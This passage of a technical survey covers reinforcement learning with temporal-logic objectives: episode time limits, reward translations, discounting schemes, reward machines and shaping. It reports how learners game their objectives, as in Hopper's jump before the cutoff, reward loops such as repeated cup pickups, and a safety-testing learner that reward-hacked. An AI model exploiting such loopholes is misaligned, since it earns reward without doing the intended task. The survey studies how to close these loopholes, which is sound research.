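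A robot that can't end its episode may still be able to postpone a failure until after the end. When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper on 300-step episodes with the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish". The jump gained some distance, and the episode ended before the fall that would have followed. Hopper's reward was numerical, but the same jump would satisfy G(¬fallen) on a 300-step trace and violate it on a slightly longer one.

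A two-state problem from the same paper shows why. The learner can stay in the first state and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn 1. Once in the second state, it can't leave, and it loses 1 at every further step. If the learner knows when the episode ends, its best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump.

Time pressure can also make risks worth taking. Pardo and colleagues trained a learner to drive a car in a slow queue. Waiting moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5, while overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. Overtaking is clearly better with one slot to go and one step left, but waiting is almost sure to succeed when there is plenty of time. The learner adjusted its risk to the remaining time almost perfectly. A delivery robot with a deadline would have the same incentive to drive dangerously in its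 last few steps.

A learner could also behave well only near the end of an episode, like the idle patrol robot. No trained learner is known to have done this with a patrol formula, though Hopper's jump shows that a learner can time an action to the final steps. In a small grid with three-step episodes and a penalty for each move, a trained learner did the opposite and gave up near the end. It knew the remaining time, so it went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stood still. Standing still is optimal on that grid, but a robot that ignored every request in its last ten steps for the same reason would leave those customers waiting if it kept working after the episode ended.

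### Writing formulas that don't depend on the cut

Someone writing a formula can first check whether it keeps its meaning when traces become finite. Artale and colleagues discuss a property for this, insensitivity to infiniteness, from earlier work by Giuseppe De Giacomo and others. The test extends a finite trace into an infinite one by adding steps at which a special "end" label is true and every other label is false. A formula passes if it always has the same truth value on the finite trace and the extended one.

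The delivery rule passes, because no requests arrive after the end and a request left pending stays unserved. The patrol formula fails, because the robot never visits the checkpoint again after the end. The result can also depend on how the author names the labels. For example, G(¬fallen) passes, but G upright fails, because "upright" is false in the added steps.

This test compares the finite trace with an extended one in which everything stops when the episode ends, so it can't show what would happen if the robot kept moving. Hopper's photo finish, for example, satisfies G(¬fallen) on both traces because the robot can't fall once everything has stopped.

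For the patrol robot, the author can replace GF checkpoint with G(F≤20 checkpoint), which requires a visit within 20 steps of every step. If the author builds the bounded operator from weak nexts, a window that runs past the end of the episode counts as satisfied. The idler then fails, and a patrol between two checkpoints becomes possible again. But the author has to choose the bound, and a robot that makes a visit on step 80 doesn't have to make another before step 100.

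### Separating time limits from real endings

If the task continues after the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend changing what the learner concludes from the stop. With r for the latest reward and v(s′) for the estimated value of the next state, the learner should update its estimate of the present state towards

- r, if the environment itself ended the run, as when Hopper falls over;
- r + γv(s′), if only the time limit ended it.

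In the second case, the learner also counts the reward it expects it would have earned after the cutoff. A jump that leads to a fall then gets a low value even if the fall comes after the time limit, as long as the learner accurately estimates the value of the mid-air state. The same rule applies to any stop that isn't part of the task, so a robot would gain nothing by switching itself off early.

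With this method, Hopper trained on 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a learner trained on 50-step episodes pushed a cube to one target after another for 1,000 steps, and reached far more targets than a learner that treated the time limit as a real ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same method for two other simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose runs reach the time limit more often than those of the other walkers tested.

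These experiments used ordinary rewards that the learner collected during the run. The method doesn't combine well with a sparse acceptance reward, which is given only at the end, because an endless task has no real end. The engineer has to reward progress during the run instead, for example when the automaton visits an accepting state. The value estimate also has to depend on the whole product state, including whether a request is pending.

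The value estimate at the cutoff may be wrong. If every run starts in the same place and lasts 50 steps, the learner may never see later situations, so it has no data for estimating their values. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting runs from varied states. That helps with the places the robot can reach, but the engineer also has to vary the automaton's starting state so that some runs begin with an old request still pending.

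### Hiding the end or making it random

An engineer can also keep the learner from knowing when the episode will end. The Hopper that couldn't see the remaining time didn't learn the photo finish. In the two-state problem, a learner without a clock can't do better than staying put.

However, hiding a fixed time limit makes training less stable. The same state is worth a lot early in an episode and little near the end, and a learner that can't observe the time averages the two values. In Pardo and colleagues' tests on standard control tasks, such learners often did much worse when there was no discounting. A learner may also infer the time from other information. Hopper's distance from the start roughly indicates how much time has passed, and a network with memory can count steps. If every episode starts the same way and nothing in it is random, a policy can depend on the time alone.

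A random end removes these clues. If the episode stops with probability 0.01 after every step, a robot can't predict which step will be the last, and a dive like Hopper's will usually end in a fall within the same episode. A constant chance of stopping works much like a discount factor. But a random end doesn't restore the meaning of the patrol formula. GF checkpoint still reduces to being at the checkpoint at the last step, and since that could be any step, the robot does best to stay there permanently instead of patrolling.

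The delivery rule works somewhat better when the episode ends at a random time, because the robot earns its reward only if no request is pending at that moment. This encourages it to deliver quickly, but also gives it another reason to avoid the screen where requests appear.

### Keeping the trace infinite

LTLf+ lets an author write with finite-trace formulas and still describe endless runs. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, place a quantifier in front of an LTLf formula to say how many of the run's prefixes, meaning its beginnings of every length, must satisfy it. Let φ be the delivery rule in LTLf, which is true of a prefix exactly when no request is pending at its end. The four quantifiers then give:

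- ∀φ: no request is ever pending after any step, so the robot must deliver at the same step as each request.
- ∃φ: no request is pending after at least one step, which is already true before the first request.
- ∀∃φ: no request is pending after infinitely many steps. This matches the original rule on endless traces.
- ∃∀φ: from some point on, no request is ever pending, so requests must stop or the robot must serve each one immediately.

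LTLf+ can express the same properties as LTL, including the patrol between two checkpoints. The patrol takes two separate quantified formulas, one requiring that infinitely many prefixes end at the north checkpoint and the other that infinitely many end at the south one. A slightly different formula, ∀∃(F north), is satisfied by a single visit to the north checkpoint, because every later prefix contains that visit.

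The main advantage is that each LTLf formula translates into an automaton on finite traces, which is easier to make deterministic than one on infinite traces. The deterministic automaton can still be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The companion logic PPLTL+ uses operators that look back from the end of each prefix and reduces this to a single exponential.

*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments with random transitions. The method combines the automata for the quantified formulas into one Büchi automaton, which may be nondeterministic. It then forms the product of this automaton with the environment and searches for regions where the robot can stay forever and keep visiting accepting states. The best policy maximizes the probability of reaching such a region. This calculation needs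 the transition probabilities, so it doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' theorem. A learner without those probabilities could use the same automaton, but its training runs would still stop, and the engineer would still have to keep those stops from counting as endings.

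## Turning acceptance into reward

On an endless run, the engineer has to reward the learner along the way, usually when the automaton visits an accepting state. A run satisfies the formula if these visits never stop, however rare they are. But a sum of rewards also depends on how often the visits happen and how soon they start, and this difference produces translation gaps.

### Frequent acceptance against certain acceptance

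Voloshin and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single choice between two actions, which can stand for two routes through the warehouse. The robot's goal is GF delivery, so it must keep delivering forever. Route A always works and lets the robot deliver at every second step. Route B lets the robot deliver at every step with probability α, but otherwise the robot gets stuck for good.

If each delivery earns 1, the expected returns are

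A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return exactly when α is above 1/(1 + γ). With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.8, A has a return of about 50 and a satisfaction probability of 1, while B has a return of about 80 and a satisfaction probability of 0.8. The learner therefore chooses B, and in one run in five the robot ends up never delivering again.

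Raising γ, a common fix for a learner that seems short-sighted, makes the problem worse here. The threshold for α falls from 0.67 at γ = 0.5 to 0.53 at γ = 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2, which is exact only in that limit. With γ close to 1, the learner in effect compares average rewards per step, which are 0.5 for A and α for B. Lowering γ shrinks the range of α above the threshold but doesn't eliminate it, because the threshold stays below 1 for every positive γ.

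The learner will accept a greater risk of failure when the safe route is slower. If A allows a delivery only at every tenth step and γ is 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.105, so the learner would accept an almost 90% chance of permanent failure.

### Early gambles against late success

Reward can also diverge from acceptance when the robot has to reach its goal only once. Suppose the formula is F delivery and the first delivery earns 1. A guaranteed delivery n steps away is worth γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, this drops below 0.5 at 69 steps, so the learner prefers a 50% chance of immediate delivery to a guaranteed delivery 69 or more steps away.

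Raising γ helps in this case. The limit rises to 693 steps with γ at 0.999 and to 6,932 with γ at 0.9999. In any one finite environment, some γ close enough to 1 ranks the policies correctly, but the engineer has to pick γ before knowing how long the routes take.

Alur and colleagues built their impossibility proof on this difficulty. They consider translating the formula F b, where b is any single label, into a reward machine, with the environment unchanged and a discount factor below 1. They describe a four-state environment and show that, for every such reward machine, there are transition probabilities under which the machine favours a policy that isn't the best for the formula.

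In that environment, the robot can head straight for the goal or enter a waiting room. The direct route may lead to a dead end, and the waiting room may release the robot to the goal at each step. Suppose first that the direct route always works and the waiting room never releases the robot. Only the direct route then satisfies the formula, so the machine must give it a higher return by some margin ε. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t add up to at most half of ε.

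Now suppose the waiting room does release the robot, but so rarely that the robot almost certainly stays inside for the first t steps. Suppose also that the direct route has a tiny chance of failing. Neither change affects the returns much, so the learner still takes the direct route, even though only the waiting room now leads to the goal with probability 1.

The effect occurs even without extreme numbers. With γ at 0.99, a waiting room that releases the robot with probability 0.001 per step is worth about 0.09, even though the robot is certain to succeed eventually. A direct route that works nine times out of ten is worth about 0.9.

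The proof doesn't rely on the machine having finitely many states, so a reward that used the robot's entire history would fail in the same way. Alur and colleagues note that the proof also applies to safety formulas such as G(¬hazard). The result doesn't rule out translations that change the environment, choose γ to suit it, or don't discount at all, and researchers have tried all three.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

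In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early method for learners that don't estimate transition probabilities. It uses a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, good transitions keep occurring and bad ones eventually stop. According to Hahn and colleagues, the method defines a separate reward for each pair, positive for good transitions and negative for bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, at least one of these rewards leads to such a policy, provided that γ and the relative size of the penalty are large enough.

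Hahn and colleagues refuted this with a four-cell grid. In the delivery robot's terms, the robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners hold a left dock and a right dock, and the opposite corner is a hazard. The robot must settle at one of the docks for good and never enter the hazard, written (FG left ∨ FG right) ∧ G(¬hazard). It can rest or drive. Driving takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and otherwise to the other cell in its column.

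The robot can always satisfy the formula by driving once and then resting at whichever dock it reaches. But the automaton has one pair for each dock, so the reward from each pair favours only that dock. A learner trained on the left dock's reward will leave the right dock and drive again, which risks entering the hazard. A learner's chance of success is 1/(2 − p) with one pair and 1/(1 + p) with the other. Both are two thirds when p is one half.

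Their other counterexample has one pair and no bad transitions, so the condition is an ordinary Büchi condition. As in the choice between routes A and B, one action is certain to satisfy the formula, but the learner prefers a risky action whenever its chance of success exceeds one half.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata solve the problem with the two docks. The learner can wait until it reaches a dock and then take the guess transition for that dock, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one in advance. Hasanbeig and colleagues used these automata in 2018 and gave the learner a constant reward for each visit to an accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues' example uses the same reward, so a learner can still prefer a policy that visits accepting states often to one that is certain to satisfy the objective.

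### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues' own method changes the environment so that each accepting transition ends the run as a success with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is below 1. The learner maximizes its chance of a successful ending. A policy that keeps making accepting transitions is certain to succeed eventually, however long it takes between them. Routes A and B therefore score 1 and α, their satisfaction probabilities.

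Errors come from policies that make some accepting transitions and then stop. Suppose a robot delivers 20 parcels and then its battery dies. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but the run may end as a success before the battery dies, with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This is 0.88 when ζ is 0.9 and 0.18 when ζ is 0.99. If the only other policy delivers forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never delivers, the learner will choose the 20-parcel policy when ζ is 0.9. It chooses correctly once ζ is above about 0.92.

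Hahn and colleagues proved that the score exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final loop. So ζ is high enough if this excess is always smaller than the difference in satisfaction probability between the best and next-best policies. The engineer knows neither quantity in an unfamiliar environment.

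They tested the effect of ζ on "deferred", a 41-state model on which Mungojerrie failed to distinguish a doomed chain of accepting transitions from a successful route when ζ was too low. They ran Q-learning five times for each value of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps per run. The estimated value of the doomed route fell as ζ rose, but reached its true value of 0 only when ζ was 0.9999.

In theory, any ζ should have worked here, because the successful route is certain to satisfy the formula and the doomed one always scores slightly less than 1. But if the doomed route had 20 accepting transitions and ζ were 0.5, it would score 0.999999, which a learner can't reliably distinguish from 1. The learner therefore made an error in estimating values, treating the two routes as equal rather than preferring the doomed one. The robot with the failing battery is a case of a true translation gap,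 because its doomed policy has the higher return.

A high ζ also delays the reward. With ζ at 0.9999, even if the policy makes an accepting transition at every step, fewer than 1% of 80-step episodes end successfully, and the rest receive no reward.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) leave the environment unchanged and use the reward that Xuan and colleagues later analysed, which applies the discount factor γ_B after accepting states and γ after all others. As both factors approach 1, the return approaches the satisfaction probability, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0, meaning that an ordinary step discounts later rewards far less than an accepting visit does.

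Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, route A is worth 0.999 and route B is worth α, its chance of success, so the learner chooses route B only if α is above 0.999. The reason for keeping γ slightly below 1 is that Xuan and colleagues' dead end can have any value when γ is 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues trained a robot on a 20-cell grid where it sometimes slips sideways. The shortest route from one corner to a safe resting place carried a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned another route that is certain to avoid the unsafe cells. The method can therefore learn a safe route, but ordinary discounting might have learned one too. With a single discount factor γ of 0.99, a learner would prefer a route certain to succeed over one with a 20% chance of failure, even if the safe route were up to 22 steps longer.

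In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) derived a simpler rule from their random endings. Every accepting transition earns 1, whether or not the run ends there. The expected total is then the chance of a successful ending divided by 1 − ζ, so policies keep the same ranking but the reward arrives much earlier. An engineer can also drop the random endings and give 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third, and so on. They summarize this rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

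Voloshin and colleagues proposed the same rule in 2023 under the name eventual discounting. The learner gets a reward of 1 in each accepting state, and the discount γ applies only after a visit to one. Every satisfying run is worth 1/(1 − γ), no matter how much time passes between visits. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.8, route A is worth 100 and route B is worth 80. The learner prefers A for every α below 1.

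Their contribution is a bound on the remaining error. A run that makes k accepting visits and then fails is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), and 1 − γᵏ is at most k log(1/γ), using the natural logarithm. Let O be the average number of accepting visits on a policy's failing runs, and m the largest such average for any policy. For each policy, the return multiplied by 1 − γ is then within O log(1/γ) of the satisfaction probability. It follows that the policy with the highest return falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most

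2m log(1/γ).

With m at 20, this comes to 0.40 when γ is 0.99 and 0.004 when γ is 0.9999. The first value is large enough to allow a serious mistake. With γ at 0.99, a robot that delivers 20 parcels and then stops scores 0.18 on a scale where a satisfying run scores 1, so the learner prefers it to a robot that has a 15% chance of delivering forever and otherwise delivers nothing. A warehouse owner might well have the same preference, but in that case GF delivery is the wrong formula for the task.

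In a finite environment m is finite, because the learner need only consider policies that pick one fixed action in each product state. If there are infinitely many policies, m can be infinite. Some policies may then make arbitrarily many accepting visits before they fail, and Voloshin and colleagues remark that nobody could tell these from successful ones in any practical amount of time.

This theorem is the main evidence for eventual discounting. Voloshin and colleagues ran experiments in two grid worlds, a continuous plane and a driving simulator, but they compared learning with and without counterfactual experience replay and kept the discounting rule the same. They judged the final behaviour by eye because its satisfaction probability is hard to calculate in continuous spaces.

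The replay technique relies on the engineer knowing the automaton completely. When the robot makes a move, the learner stores it once for every automaton state the robot could have been in. The robot can then also learn from a trip made with no request pending what would have happened if it had owed a delivery. This sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator. The technique doesn't change the reward, so it can't introduce a new gap.

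### Thresholds that depend on the environment

Random endings, two discount factors and eventual discounting all have the same kind of guarantee for finite environments. If the parameter is close enough to 1, every best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the formula. How close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. According to Alur and colleagues, people who use random endings set the parameter to a large default value. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still says it is unclear how to choose the key settings in practice.

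An extremely high discount factor also causes problems. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that algorithms for discounted rewards become slower and less stable as the discount factor approaches 1. Over long horizons, the values of good and bad actions can also become too close for a neural network to distinguish.

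Alur and colleagues also proved a limit on translations into discounted reward that can modify the environment. They call a translation robust if every policy close enough to optimal for the reward is also near-optimal for the formula, however strictly "near-optimal" is defined. No robust translation exists for formulas such as G(¬hazard) if each step in the modified environment uses at most one step in the original. Small changes in the transition probabilities have little effect on a discounted return, but they can turn the best policy for G(¬hazard) into one that always fails. This matters in practice because training usually produces policies that are only near-optimal.

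### The cost of removing urgency

Eventual discounting ranks routes A and B correctly because it does not penalize time between deliveries. For the same reason, the learner gains no reward by delivering sooner. The table compares four policies, each of which makes its first accepting visit immediately if it makes any. The discounted columns are scaled so that a policy certain to accept at every step scores 1.

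| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average reward | One discount, 0.99 | Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | Eventual discounting, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every 2 steps, always | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Accepts every step with probability 0.8, otherwise never | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accepts every 1,000 steps, always | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Accepts for 20 steps, then never again | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

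Under eventual discounting, a robot that delivers every 1,000 steps scores the same as one that delivers every two. The learner may settle on either, and at any step waiting can score as well as acting. Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors score the faster robot clearly higher, but they also score the slow robot that is certain to deliver below the gamble.

Adjusting the discount factors cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose failure scores 0, fast and certain success scores 1, and slow but certain success scores v. If v is 1, the learner has no reason to hurry. If v is below 1, a fast gamble with a success probability between v and 1 beats the slow, certain option, because the gamble's expected score equals its success probability. The engineer has to decide how much certainty to give up for a faster delivery, because the discount factors determine that amount even if nobody considered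 it.

An engineer who cares about delay can put a deadline in the formula, so that a late delivery counts as a failure. The engineer can also have the learner maximize the probability of satisfying the formula and use speed only to break ties between policies.

### Rewarding the long-run average

With average reward, the engineer doesn't have to choose a discount factor, and a delay at the start of a run doesn't lower the average. But using average reward isn't enough if each accepting visit earns a reward of 1, because route B then has the higher average whenever α is above one half.

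Alur and colleagues describe an easy solution for reachability and safety goals. For F delivery, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first delivery. For G(¬hazard), it gives 1 at every step until the robot enters a hazard. In both cases the long-run average reward is 1 on satisfying runs and 0 on the rest, so its expected value equals the satisfaction probability.

For GF b, they proved that no reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment. Such a machine must give a higher average reward when b is always true than when b is never true. Because the machine has only finitely many states, the average when b is true once in a million steps is close to the average when b is never true. A policy that is certain to make b true at that rate therefore earns less than one that, with probability slightly below 1, makes b true at every step.

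Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for one environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can for every LTL formula. The two results are consistent because the new machine reads the whole transition (state, action and next state), while the earlier proof covers only machines that read labels.

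The construction is easiest to follow when the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The engineer finds groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever and keep visiting accepting states, then fixes one action for each state in these groups. The robot earns 1 at every step it spends in such a group, including the steps between accepting visits. If it takes a different action there, it earns nothing from then on. The robot therefore earns 1 at both steps of route A's loop, so A averages 1 and B averages α.

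The fixed actions prevent a loophole. A group may also contain a loop that never visits an accepting state, such as standing still next to the drop-off point. Without the fixed actions, a robot could stay in that loop and still earn 1 at every step.

If the engineer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record every transition the robot makes and base the reward on that record. The record may at first wrongly indicate that the robot is in a safe group. But if the robot repeats the same actions forever, the machine will almost surely record all their possible outcomes and correct the reward. The translation is also robust, meaning that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best.

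The drawback is that the machine needs a separate state for each set of transitions the robot may have seen. A product with 1,200 states, four actions per state and two outcomes per action has 9,600 transitions, and so up to 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ such sets. If the engineer knows the possible transitions in advance, as someone with a reliable map of the warehouse may, the machine is about as small as the automaton.

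*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also gives a learning algorithm for average rewards. In round k, it runs a standard discounted learner with γ set to 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail, and every policy the algorithm returns from some round on is optimal. Nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that round, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

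### Learning without resets

Kazemi and colleagues use a much smaller machine by restricting both the formulas and the environments. Their learner has a single endless run, and the environment must be communicating, meaning the robot can get from any state to any other under some policy. The formula must be an absolute liveness property, which remains true if any finite sequence of events is added at the start. GF delivery and FG docked qualify, but G(¬hazard) doesn't.

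The delivery rule G(request → F delivery) isn't an absolute liveness property either. A trace with no requests and no deliveries satisfies it, but the same trace with one request added at the start does not. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting an F in front of any satisfiable formula makes it an absolute liveness property. If the delivery rule is changed this way and requests eventually stop for good, the robot no longer has to serve those still pending.

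The learner earns 1 for each accepting transition, the same reward that failed with routes A and B. It works here because the robot can't get permanently stuck in a communicating environment, so route B can't exist. If any policy can satisfy the formula, some policy satisfies it with certainty, and frequent acceptance no longer conflicts with certain acceptance. The average reward rises with the number of accepting transitions per step, so the learner also has an incentive to reach them quickly. A warehouse with a staircase the robot could fall down is not a communicating environment.

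The automaton can still get stuck even if the robot can't. Once the robot has guessed that it will stay at the left dock, it can't change its guess to the right one. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its first state but incurs a penalty. The penalty must be large enough that resetting repeatedly is never worthwhile. If some policy resets only once every ten steps, their proof requires a penalty greater than 10. The required penalty again depends on the unknown environment.

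Kazemi and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current product state, which is the kind their algorithm learns. A robot with unlimited memory could stay docked for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of a robot that stays docked forever, yet it never satisfies FG docked. They report that their method reliably found optimal policies on a single endless run, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the automaton could get stuck.

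They also combine a formula with a separate average reward, which the learner maximizes among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. The robot that earns its reward by sweeping but must keep delivering can then sweep for longer and longer stretches between deliveries, so the waits grow without limit. It still satisfies the formula, and its average reward reaches the maximum of 1. With discounted reward, by contrast, no best policy exists.

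A robot with finite memory can come close to the maximum. In their example, a cycle with k rewarded steps averages k/(k + 2), so coming within 0.01 of the maximum takes 198 rewarded steps per delivery. An engineer who wants prompt service could attach the separate reward to deliveries. The learner would then use speed only to choose among policies that satisfy the formula equally well.

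## Adding intermediate reward

A learner rewarded only for acceptance may never complete the task by random exploration. Toro Icarte and colleagues offered a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. After 30 million steps, an ordinary learner did no better than a random policy. Designers therefore add shaping, which is extra reward for partial progress such as picking up a cup or opening a door. The learner can then collect the extra reward without finishing the task.

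### Loops that pay

Suppose a designer wants a robot to bring coffee to an office and draws a reward machine with two states, "no coffee" and "coffee". Picking up a cup earns 1 and moves the machine to "coffee". Putting the cup down outside the office moves it back, and delivering the cup earns 10 and ends the episode. If the robot keeps picking up the cup and putting it down, with one pickup every four steps, it earns

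1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁴),

which is about 25 with γ at 0.99. A robot that delivers the coffee earns at most 11, even if the office is next door. The looping robot never satisfies F delivery, so this is a translation gap.

The designer could raise the final reward to 30, but the right amount depends on γ and on the distance to the office. With γ at 0.999, the same loop is worth 250. The designer could also remove the reset, so that the machine stays in "coffee" after the first pickup. The loop then earns no reward, but a robot that drops the cup can still collect the final reward by reaching the office without it, unless the delivery label requires a cup.

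In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a learner trained to create dangerous situations for a mobile robot found a loop of this kind. It earned a risk score at every step, and learned to create medium-risk situations over and over. Ending the episode when this went on too long reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the learner earned only the highest risk score of the episode, reward hacking no longer appeared in the test runs, and the learner found more collisions.

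Another repair is to make the extra reward conditional on success. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a language model to judge long pieces of work, and rewards its tool use only when its final judgment is correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgment. The condition alone isn't enough for the coffee robot, because the robot could still make 20 pickups before delivering.

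Even without a loop, rewarding sub-goals can make a learner finish each one quickly at the expense of the whole task. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine, with a bonus for completing that transition. The coffee-fetching policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another one would make the whole trip shorter. On HalfCheetah, the robot ran at full speed to each marker and overshot it. It completed about six laps, while a learner trained on the whole task completed nine.

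### Shaping with potentials

Potential-based shaping removes the profit from loops. The designer gives each product state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the learner receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this doesn't change which policies are best.

Let the potential be 1 when the robot has coffee and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the cup now earns 0.99, each further step of holding it costs 0.01, and putting it down costs 1. If the robot picks up the cup, holds it for a step, puts it down and waits for a step, the discounted total is

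0.99 − (0.99 × 0.01) − (0.99² × 1) + 0 = 0.

Over any n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run is endless, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to 0, so every policy receives the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), whether or not it loops.

The cancellation requires the shaping term to use the learner's own discount factor. If the designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the robot receives no penalty for holding the cup. A robot that picks up a cup at once and keeps it forever earns 1. If a delivery is also worth 1, a robot that delivers the cup earns the same, because the potential it loses at the office cancels the delivery reward.

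The end of the episode can cause a similar problem. If the episode stops while the robot is holding a cup, the robot keeps γⁿΦ(sₙ), so it gains by grabbing one on the last step. Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 prevents this. If the time limit isn't part of the task, designers can instead have the learner include the estimated value of sₙ, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. Shaping lowers an accurate estimate by exactly Φ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover potential.

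Bad endings need the same potential as good ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically from the reward machine. In their coffee task, with γ at 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the pickup, −1 after it and 0 at the end, whether the robot delivers the coffee or steps on a decoration. A robot that breaks a decoration therefore receives an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 or 1. The total returns show that this isn't a loophole:

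| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee on step 10 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| Break a decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wander forever without coffee | 0 | 0.90 |

Shaping adds 0.9 to every return, so breaking a decoration is still worse than delivering. But the theorem concerns only the best policies and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one. In these experiments, shaping helped ordinary learners in grid worlds but not in continuous environments. Shaping preserves any best policy that exploits a loophole in the formula. It can still affect which of several tied policies the learner learns, as it did with FrozenLake's avoidable trigger.

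### Paying once for each kind of progress

A designer can also stop loops by limiting how often each transition earns reward. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) proposes CyclER, which rewards each automaton transition at most once between visits to an accepting state. CyclER lists the automaton paths that reach an accepting state without looping on the way. Each transition on a path of n transitions is worth 1/n, and the learner receives the rewards for whichever path gives it the highest total.

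In one task, the learner must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region. A run that reaches red and then green earns 2/3. It can't earn more by repeating those transitions and must reach yellow to start a new round. The learner also sees which transitions it has already used, since its next reward depends on them.

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three continuous environments where the learner could also earn a separate reward unrelated to the formula. CyclER learners averaged between 1.8 and 2.6 accepting visits per run. Learners given an unshaped acceptance reward made none in any environment. When Shah and colleagues removed the separate reward, the unshaped learners averaged 0.8, 0 and 0.6 visits, so pursuit of the separate reward explains only part of their failure.

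CyclER still depends on how much weight the engineer gives the formula. In the three-region task, learners earned 62.7 from bonus regions and made no accepting visits when the weight was 100. When it was 300, they earned 37.2 and made two accepting visits per run.

### Neglecting one of several goals

Some automata have several accepting sets, and a run satisfies the formula only if it visits each set infinitely often. For the patrol formula GF north ∧ GF south, the automaton can have one set for each checkpoint. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step at either checkpoint. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stays at the north checkpoint gets a discounted return of 100, while one that patrols between checkpoints ten steps apart gets about 10.5.

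The designer can remove this incentive by rewarding only checkpoints that the robot hasn't yet visited in the current round. The learner must also be able to observe which ones remain. Cai, Xiao and colleagues show why in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, using the example of a robot that starts between two goals. In the ordinary product, the middle state is the same whichever goal the robot visited last, so a policy that always takes the same action there can never alternate between the goals. A policy that chooses at random would visit both, but some widely used deep-learning algorithms learn only deterministic policies.

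Cai and colleagues therefore add the list of unvisited sets to the automaton's state. A robot that stays at the north checkpoint gets no more reward until it has visited the south one, so the loop it settles into yields reward for every set or for none. They use two discount factors, as Bozkurt and colleagues do, and prove that the policy with the highest return also maximizes the satisfaction probability when the factors are close enough to 1. With n accepting sets, the list can multiply the number of automaton states by 2ⁿ. An automaton that goes through the sets in a fixed order needs only about n times as many states, but the reward is sparser if it accepts just once per round.

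### Robustness scores

A robustness score gives partial credit by measuring how strongly a trace satisfies or violates a formula. In the version that Li and colleagues proposed in 2016, the condition "distance to the goal is below 0.2" scores 0.2 minus the distance. The score of a longer formula follows from these rules:

- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score.
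- "Always A" takes A's lowest score at any step.
- "Eventually A" takes A's highest score at any step.

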